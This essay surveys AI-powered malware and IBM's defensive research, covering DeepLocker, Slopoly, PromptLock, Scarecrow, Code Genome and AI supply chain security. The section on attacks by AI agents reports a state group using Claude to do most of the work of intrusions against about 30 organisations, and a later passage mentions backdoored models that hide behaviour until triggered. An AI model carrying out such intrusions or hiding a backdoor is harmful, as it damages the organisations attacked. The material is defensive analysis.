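IBM's own specialists were still sceptical of AI-powered malware in *Forget the fearmongering*, an IBM article apparently from about 2024. In it, Kosinski reported that X-Force, IBM's team for investigating attacks and testing defences, had found no evidence of attackers generating new malware with AI. Criminals were using AI mainly for simple scripts and deception. In Hong Kong, scammers had used an AI-generated video conference to persuade a victim to transfer $25 million.

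Ruben Boonen, who develops attack tools for X-Force's tests of clients' defences, told Kosinski that no demonstration so far had used AI to do something "that was not possible without it". DeepLocker, which came from Boonen's own company, looks like a counterexample, since it needed machine learning to use a face as a key. But the article does not mention DeepLocker, and Boonen was probably thinking of newer experiments with language models. The security company HYAS built two of these in 2023. BlackMamba had ChatGPT write malicious code while the program ran, and EyeSpy examined the victim's computer and chose a method of attack. Boonen doubted that either would work against X-Force's clients.

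Boonen expected to take the threat more seriously if the models kept improving. Kevin Henson, who analyses malware at X-Force, argued that a language model would write less complex code than a person would, because it had learned from existing examples. His argument has become less convincing, because language models now write much of the world's new software.

In early 2026, X-Force found malware that a language model had probably written, and IBM named it Slopoly. A criminal group that steals data and demands ransoms had used it to keep access to a victim's server for more than a week. The code had the thorough comments and clear names typical of AI-written software. One comment wrongly described the program as "polymorphic", meaning able to rewrite itself.

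IBM judged Slopoly "mediocre at best" and suspected that a less advanced model had produced it. The group already had several other ways into the server and installed Slopoly late in the attack, so it may have been testing the program. Slopoly contacted the attackers' server every 30 seconds, which is the kind of beaconing that BAYWATCH was designed to detect.

Slopoly made Kosinski's report that nobody had found such malware out of date, but it does not refute Boonen, because a person could easily have written it. Using AI saved the criminals time. IBM expects attackers to write malware for a single use, which would make it harder to link attacks to the same group. It would also weaken signature-based detection, since a signature for one attack's code might never match anything again.

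AI has also shortened the time defenders have to repair their software. Mark Hughes, who runs IBM's security services, told IBM's in-house publication in 2026 that a year earlier attackers had taken an average of 23 days to exploit a published flaw, and that the newest models had cut this to nine hours. He did not explain how IBM measured these times. The ReDeBug team's 2012 warning covered only the search for vulnerable programs, and AI now speeds up the rest of the attack.

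Malware that consults a language model as it runs is still less common than malware that a model helped to write. The security company ESET announced PromptLock in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. PromptLock used a language model to write the scripts that searched a victim's files and acted on them. IBM's Slopoly article mentions PromptLock alongside PromptSpy, PROMPTFLUX and VoidLink, and describes such cases as isolated and as the work of either researchers or well-funded attackers.

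These programs use AI more ambitiously than DeepLocker did, but they are often easier to investigate. Language models are large, so the malware usually contacts one on another computer, and defenders can look for that traffic. Its requests are also in ordinary language, so an analyst who finds them can read what the attacker wanted, whereas DeepLocker's neural network contains only numbers.

### Attacks by AI agents

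Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

An AI agent can examine a network, try something and change its approach when that fails. This fits Stoecklin's warning that AI would let attacks act "autonomously and adaptively" much better than DeepLocker does, so he was right about the direction of AI-powered attacks.

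Investigators learned of the campaign through Anthropic's records of what the attackers asked Claude to do. This method would not work for DeepLocker, which used no such service. Attackers who run a language model on their own machines can also avoid leaving such records.

### Whether anyone has caught a program like DeepLocker

None of these cases involves a neural network that unlocks a payload for a chosen person. IBM predicted such attacks in 2018, but its 2026 article listing examples of AI in malware does not include one, which suggests that X-Force did not know of a publicly reported case.

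The lack of cases is better evidence against widespread ransomware of this kind than against spying. If a program like DeepLocker released ransomware, the victim would notice at once, and investigators searching the computer for the source of the encryption would have a good chance of finding the video-conferencing program and the neural network inside it. If the payload quietly copied a few documents, the victim might never call an investigator.

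Someone may also have a copy of DeepLocker without knowing it. The copy could be in a collection of suspicious files, labelled as ordinary conferencing software. An analyst who searched the collection for programs containing neural networks would still have to work out which of them used one to produce a decryption key.

Golo Mühr, who later wrote IBM's report on Slopoly, gave Kosinski a simpler explanation for why malware rarely contains AI. He said criminals adopt a technology after ordinary software developers do, and only if it repays the effort. Ransomware, for example, spread widely once most companies had adopted Microsoft's system for managing their computers, which gave attackers a common target. Ordinary programs with built-in neural networks are now common, so by Mühr's reasoning one obstacle to a program like DeepLocker is gone. But the effort may still not be worthwhile, because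 most criminals don't need to hide their ransomware from everyone except one person.

### The defences IBM recommended

In the post announcing DeepLocker, IBM Research (2018) recommended using AI in detection tools, automating more of security teams' work, and using deception to misdirect or shut down attacks. It also suggested monitoring how applications behaved across many users' devices and raising an alarm when a new application behaved unexpectedly. It did not suggest inspecting the neural networks inside applications, although DeepLocker hid its trigger condition in one.

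Comparing a program's behaviour across devices is well suited to detecting this threat. If a million people use the same conferencing program and it starts rewriting documents on one computer, that computer stands out, even if no rule covers the payload's behaviour. But the alarm comes only once the payload is running, so, as with other behaviour-based detection, it can come too late when the damage is quick.

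Jang worked on several of these defences. *Threat Intelligence Computing* (2018), which Jang wrote with Xiaokui Shu, Stoecklin and others, was about threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. The team represented activity on computers as a graph, a map of which programs had opened which files and contacted which machines, and built a language for searching it. They tried it in a two-week competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and uncovered several attack campaigns. *Evidential Cyber Threat Hunting* (2021), by Jang, Kirat and others, described how software could help analysts propose explanations of suspicious activity and gather evidence for them.

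Such a graph would not reveal DeepLocker while it was waiting, because a conferencing program normally uses the camera. It would be more useful after the attack, when analysts could trace the encrypted files back to the conferencing program and then find every other computer that had it. That would partly address the concern of Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol about the machines on which the payload had never unlocked.

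EdgeTorrent, which dblp lists among Jang's 2023 papers, applied machine learning to the same kind of graph to detect intrusions as they happened. A system that has learned how a conferencing program normally behaves might flag the program if it suddenly opens thousands of documents. This approach is close to what IBM recommended in 2018, and it too works only if the payload does something visible.

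A detector that uses AI gives attackers a new target. In the conference slides *AI and Security*, Stoecklin (2021) listed attacks on AI systems alongside attacks that use AI. Jang and five colleagues addressed attacks on AI systems in 2023 with URET, a toolkit for testing whether small changes to an input make a machine-learning system misjudge it. Earlier tests had concentrated on images, which remain valid after almost any small change. Random changes to a program are likely to break it, so URET searched for combinations of permitted changes that kept the input valid. It would help the makers of an AI detector find inputs that the detector misjudges, but it was not a way to detect DeepLocker.

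A 2024 paper by Jang, William Blair and two others concerned limits on what a program may ask the operating system to do. It dealt with microservices, the small programs that together make up many online services. A similar limit on a desktop conferencing program could be a strong defence, because the program has no need to rewrite a user's whole document folder. Even if WannaCry unlocked, it could then be unable to encrypt most of the files. But people expect desktop programs to do many things, including saving recordings and sending documents, so a strict limit would sometimes block legitimate use.

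### Scarecrow

Scarecrow put IBM's recommendation about deception into practice. Jialong Zhang, Zhongshu Gu and five others, including all three DeepLocker presenters, proposed giving ordinary computers the signs of a sandbox that evasive malware checks for, so that the malware would misidentify a victim's machine as an analyst's and do nothing. They published the idea in 2020 as *Scarecrow Deactivating Evasive Malware via Its Own Evasive Logic*, and IBM received a patent on it in 2021, *Deactivating evasive malware*, by Gu, Huang and colleagues.

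Malware that avoids anything resembling a sandbox will not run on computers protected by Scarecrow, but if its authors remove that check, it will also run in real sandboxes, where analysts can watch it. In the team's tests, Scarecrow deactivated 89.56% of evasive malware samples, as well as variants of the ransomware families WannaCry and Locky. It had little or no effect on the most commonly used legitimate programs.

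Scarecrow's overall benefit depends on how much malware makes such checks. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) analysed 183,340 programs and found evasive techniques in more than 40% of the malware collected in 2020. IBM Research had cited a figure of 98% in its DeepLocker post. If Scarecrow did as well everywhere as in its own test, it would stop about 36% of all malware on the lower figure and 88% on the higher one. The two figures probably differ because the sources counted different things as evasion, and Scarecrow can exploit only the checks it is built to satisfy.

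Scarecrow makes a computer look like a sandbox, which does not stop malware that does not check for one. *Fast and Efficient Malware Detection with Joint Static and Dynamic Features* (2022) points out that some malware waits for evidence of a person, such as a mouse click. DeepLocker is an extreme case because it waits for one particular person. It also escapes the dilemma that Scarecrow creates, because it can run in a sandbox without checking for one and still reveal nothing.

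Scarecrow might nevertheless have stopped the 2018 demonstration at a later stage. Before encrypting anything, the original WannaCry tried to contact a certain web address and shut down if it got an answer. If IBM's copy still had that check, Scarecrow could have shut the ransomware down by faking an answer after the right face had unlocked it. An attacker who knew about this could choose a payload that made no checks, so relying on this defence would be unwise.

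### Code Genome

Kirat and Jang returned to Black Hat in August 2024 to present Code Genome, a system for identifying what a program's code does. Attackers who tamper with software before its release can leave its name, description and even its digital signature looking correct. Users rarely have the time or skill to check the code, so they trust those labels.

The usual fingerprint of a file, a short string calculated from its contents, shows whether two files are identical but is little help in judging how they differ, because changing a single bit produces a completely different fingerprint. Jang (2022), in *Code Genome*, described an alternative fingerprint, or "gene", based on what the code does. The system translates a program's machine code into a common form, removes differences that do not affect its behaviour, and calculates the gene from the result. According to *Code Genome* (2023),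 by Schales, Kirat and colleagues, the same source code should give the same gene even when developers build it with different tools or for different kinds of processor.

Code Genome continues Jang's earlier work on matching code. Unlike ReDeBug, which needed a program's source code, it can work on compiled programs whose source code has not been released. IBM also planned a large database of genes from open-source software that analysts could use to identify the parts of an unfamiliar program.

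IBM Research's Black Hat talk, *Uncovering Supply Chain Attack with Code Genome Framework*, was due to show the system detecting the XZ backdoor. This was malicious code that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. An engineer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that some logins had become slightly slow. Comparing the genes of successive versions could draw attention to such code without relying on luck. IBM released the core of the system as open source, but the slides and abstract give no figures for how often it would miss a backdoor or flag a harmless change.

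Of Jang's later projects, Code Genome looks the most useful against a program like DeepLocker before it finds its target. Suppose attackers had tampered with a popular conferencing program, as happened with CCleaner. A comparison with the genuine version would show new code that passed camera images to a neural network and used the output to decrypt something. An analyst could see that a conferencing program had no good reason to do this, even without knowing the target's face or unlocking the payload.

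The comparison requires a genuine version that the attackers have not altered. If they had changed the developers' source code, the official program would contain the addition too, and analysts would have to notice it as a change from the previous release. A normal update might also add a neural network, perhaps to blur the background of a call. If the attackers had written the whole conferencing program themselves, analysts would have nothing to compare it with, though the database might still help them set aside the familiar open-source parts and concentrate on the rest.

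Code Genome also would not reveal whom the network was trained to recognise. A gene describes what code computes, but the information about a face is in the network's learned weights, and two networks trained on different people can run on identical code.

### AI supply chain security

Jang now manages IBM's AI Supply Chain Security team, according to IBM's current biography. Kirat was in the same group by the time of the 2024 talk, as Black Hat's *Dhilung Kirat* (2024) shows. AI supply chain security covers the models, data and software that companies take from others and build into their own products. Many developers download a trained neural network from a public collection instead of training one, much as they reuse other people's code.

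People who download AI models often cannot be sure that a model came from its stated author or that nobody has tampered with it. Participants at an industry meeting in September 2024, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), described verifying this as an unsolved problem. They also worried about attackers adding backdoored models, which behave normally until they receive a certain input.

Tracking a model after its release is difficult too. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that models with known weaknesses persisted in other people's code, modified models and finished applications, and that researchers could follow their spread only by combining several unconnected data sources. ReDeBug had addressed the same kind of problem in ordinary software.

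Better records of a neural network's origin would help against a version of DeepLocker that replaced a known network in a legitimate program, because a scanner could detect that the network was no longer the one the developer had chosen. They would help less against attackers who trained their own network and distributed it in their own program, because the records could correctly identify its maker without showing what the network had learned to recognise.
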